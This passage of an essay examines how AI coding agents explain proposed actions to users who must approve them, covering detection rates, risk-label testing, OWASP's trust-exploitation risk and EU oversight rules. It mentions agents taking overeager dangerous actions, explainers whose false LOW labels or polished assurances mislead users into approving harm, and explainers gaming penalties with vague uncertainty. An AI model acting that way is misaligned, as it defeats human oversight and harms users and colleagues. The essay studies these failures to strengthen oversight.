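Weng's prototype, about 500 lines of Python, examines a command and any local script it names. Weng ran it on two public catalogues compiled by other people. One lists known misuses of ordinary Unix programs, and the other lists everyday usage.

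| Prototype's response | 1,330 known misuses | 28,798 ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Named a hazard | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Marked the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Passed it without a flag | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The last two rows depend on a trust list of programs that may run without asking the user. Every misuse that passed went through a program on that list. A shorter list would stop more misuse but mark even more ordinary commands as uninspectable. Weng concludes that the designer of a program that only inspects commands before they run can adjust this trade-off but can't eliminate it.

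The "uninspectable" mark is also a poor warning, because it appeared more often on ordinary commands than on misuses. If 3% of commands were misuses and these rates held, a command with a named hazard would have about a 10% chance of being a misuse, and one marked "uninspectable" about a 2% chance. Users would be right to pay more attention to the named hazards, but they would have to pick them out from a much larger number of uninformative prompts.

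In daily use, the 87.0% could be much lower. The catalogue covers 6,503 tools and counts every example once, but a developer runs a few familiar commands repeatedly. For 83.4% of the ordinary commands, the only problem was that the tool wasn't on the trust list, and a product could add the tools its users run most.

The 10.0% is also uncertain. Weng reduced it from 15.0% by adding missing checks and measured both versions on the same catalogue, so the prototype may do worse on misuses that the catalogue doesn't contain. Some of the 133 misses, though, were harmless operations such as creating a folder. The prototype also caught all 22 misleading cases that Weng had written, but Weng warns against relying on that result. An earlier version also had a perfect score on its own test cases but missed common misuses.

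Weng did not test the prototype with live agents. Weng also assumed, but did not build, the protected channel and the barrier that would keep an agent from acting outside the program's view. The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether users understand the generated text. In the earlier example, "Drops 14 tables on db-stg-02" would faithfully describe what `npm test` does, but it would only help a developer who knows that `db-stg-02` is the team's staging database.

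### Claims that link to evidence

A third option is to link each claim to the record behind it, so that a reader who doubts a sentence can open one event instead of searching the whole log. Hossain and colleagues did this in their consequence statement, which may have reduced unsafe approvals compared with a log of the same facts.

That saves time only for people who open the link, and in the quiz experiment by Kim and colleagues, most participants never opened one. So the prompt itself could show a short piece of evidence. For `npm test`, it could show the line `"pretest": "node reset-db.js"`, which takes up no more room than a link to `package.json`.

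A link can also make an unsupported claim look well founded. If an explainer writes "No data will be lost" and links to `package.json`, the link works, but nothing in the file supports the sentence. A program can check that a quotation appears in its source, but it is harder to check that the claim follows from the quotation. For that, a developer would need readers who judge each claim from the linked evidence alone. These readers would also have to look for hazards that the explanation leaves out, since an explanation can support every sentence it contains and still not mention the database.

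A product could combine the three approaches. Program code would print the scripts and the database address, and a separate model would compare them with the user's request, citing a printed line in each sentence. Even if the model were wrong, the user would still have the printed scripts and address.

### How to test a risk label

A developer can't tell from a single prompt whether LOW was the right label, so they have to look at many. In this invented example, a product labels 1,000 actions, and the developer later finds out which were harmful.

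| Label | Actions | Harmful | Rate of harm | Share of all harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOW | 900 | 9 | 1% | 33% |
| MEDIUM | 80 | 8 | 10% | 30% |
| HIGH | 20 | 10 | 50% | 37% |

The LOW label is right 99% of the time, and the share of actions that are harmful rises steadily from LOW to HIGH. Yet a third of all harmful actions are labeled LOW, because the product gives that label to nine tenths of its actions. Users who approve every LOW action without reading it therefore have an unsafe approval rate of at least 33%, however careful they are with the rest.

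Whether a 1% rate of harm counts as "LOW" depends on how the harm from a bad approval compares with the benefit of a safe one. If the harm is 19 times the benefit, approving all 900 LOW actions gains 891 units of benefit and loses 171. If it is 999 times the benefit, the loss is 8,991, and the user would do better to refuse them all.

The counts are also small. Nine cases in 900 are consistent with a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.9%, and ten in 20 with a rate between about 30% and 70%. A developer with this table could be fairly confident about the order of the labels but not about the exact rate for HIGH.

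### Deciding what counts as harm

For its own test, Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in real work, and someone then has to capture and label it.

This method would be less suitable for testing explanations because it could rate the most convincing false labels as the most accurate. A false LOW label can persuade a user to approve a harmful action, and if nobody notices the damage, the record will show a harmless action with a correct label.

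It would be better to start from what the actions do. The developer could run a sample of them in disposable copies of the projects and record what each one deleted, changed or sent. Reviewers who haven't seen the label would compare that record with the user's request and count any serious loss or disclosure the user hadn't asked for as harm. The sample should include actions that users refused. If users refuse the worst actions and the developer leaves those out, actions labelled HIGH will look safer than they are. Some effects, such as those of an email to a colleague, are hard to reproduce in a copy, so the developer would also need to ask users some weeks later about any damage.

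### Severe harm that rarely happens

The table counts a lost scratch file and a lost customer database as one harm each. Suppose eight of the nine harmful LOW actions each lead to one lost hour of work and the ninth leads to 1,000, while each harmful MEDIUM action leads to five lost hours and each harmful HIGH action to 20. LOW actions then account for 1,008 of the 1,248 lost hours, or 81%.

A sample can easily miss an event like the ninth. If a developer finds no severe harm in n actions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Finding none among 900 LOW actions rules out only rates above about one in 300. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 LOW actions without a severe case.

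Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few of the rare dangerous cases, so they used synthetic ones to test safety. For a risk label, constructed cases can show how often the explainer calls a severe hazard LOW. To estimate how often a LOW action is severe in real use, the developer also needs the base rate:

P(severe | LOW) = P(severe) × P(LOW | severe) / P(LOW)

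If one action in 10,000 is severe, and the explainer labels 10% of severe actions and 90% of all actions LOW, then about one in 90,000 actions labelled LOW is severe. The real rate would be higher if real hazards are harder to recognise than constructed ones, which seems likely. For the worst types of harm, a product could skip the label and always show a full prompt when program code detects, for example, that a command will delete shared data.

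### What the words should cover

For `npm test`, a better explanation would be: "Deletes every table in the staging database your team shares, then runs the tests. Could not determine whether a backup exists." It puts the irreversible effect first, mentions the other people affected, and states what the explainer couldn't determine.

A claim that an action is reversible is most useful when it includes how to reverse it. A developer can check "Git can restore these files" but has to take "safe to undo" on trust. The explanation should also include who is affected, because the user may be deciding for colleagues who will never see the prompt. For example, a developer may be happy to lose their own test data but not other people's.

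An explanation needs to be specific about what is uncertain. "May delete data" fits a great many commands, so users would soon learn to skip it. If the explanation says "Could not determine which database this script will use", they know what to look up. Weng's results suggest that a general admission of ignorance could appear often, and users would soon stop noticing it. An explainer might also overuse "could not determine" if its developer penalised wrong labels but not admissions of ignorance. The developer could detect this by counting how many of the supposedly unknown facts were in files the explainer was allowed to read.

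These suggestions follow from the evidence on omissions and habituation, but the approval experiments did not compare phrasings.

### What OWASP and the EU AI Act require

OWASP (2025), a non-profit organisation that publishes software security guidance, worked with more than 100 experts on its 2026 list of the ten most critical risks of AI agents. The ninth, ASI09, is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, describe it as confident, polished explanations that misled people into approving harmful actions. They present all ten risks as having already happened, but they name a real case for only six, and ASI09 is not one of them.

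Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, gives the example of an assistant that tells a finance worker a payment to a supplier is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. Manipulated information has influenced that check, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment. Sotiropoulos also warns of "fake explainability" and recommends approval of each action as one safeguard against agent risks in general. That safeguard is weakest in the situation ASI09 describes, unless the user has information that doesn't come from the agent.

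SecureFlag, a security training company, gives more specific advice on a page that draws on OWASP's list. It recommends avoiding persuasive or emotional language where safety is at stake, and using cues such as "unverified" and "low certainty". This advice would rule out "This is completely safe, you can go ahead" but allow a calm sentence such as "Run the test suite".

The EU AI Act covers overreliance in its rules on human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, and stay alert to their own tendency to trust the system's output too much or without thinking, which the Act calls automation bias.

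These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports. They will apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS. For high-risk systems embedded in products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. A coding agent on a developer's laptop will usually fall outside both groups, but an agent that ranks job applicants could fall under Annex III.

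Awareness of automation bias may not help much by itself. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, reading about the risks of AI lowered people's trust in it without making them more confident about when to rely on it. A company could remind users of automation bias in every prompt without helping them recognise a false explanation. The requirement that people can detect anomalies is more demanding, because it is hard to meet if the only evidence about an action comes from the agent that proposed it.

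### The time it takes to read

Fuller explanations take longer to read, and busy users may skip them. Zhong and colleagues conclude from their 290 reports that "Excessive, uninformative approval prompts drive users to always allow." Longer text might make prompts more informative, but it also adds to the burden that leads people to turn them off. Trębacz and colleagues attribute careless approvals to a lack of expertise, fatigue, or both. Fuller explanations could help users who lack expertise, but they could also worsen fatigue.

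The consequence statement added 17 seconds to each decision compared with a short description. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI, 720 would have needed a user's approval in manual mode. If a fuller explanation added 17 seconds to each of those prompts, they would take an extra 3.4 hours in total. Few users would accept that delay when nearly all the requests are harmless.

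A product could reserve the fuller text for risky actions. In the invented example, showing it only for actions labelled MEDIUM or HIGH would add 28 minutes per 1,000 actions, compared with 4.7 hours for showing it every time. But users would get only the short text for the one-third of harmful actions that the explainer labelled LOW. The product could instead decide when to show the fuller text using facts that code can establish, such as whether a command deletes files outside the project. This would avoid relying on the label, but it would miss hazards that the code can't detect.

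Putting the command's effect first adds no reading time. The improved explanation for `npm test` has 21 words and takes about five seconds to read. A user who spends only 1.7 seconds on it still reads about the first seven words, "Deletes every table in the staging database".
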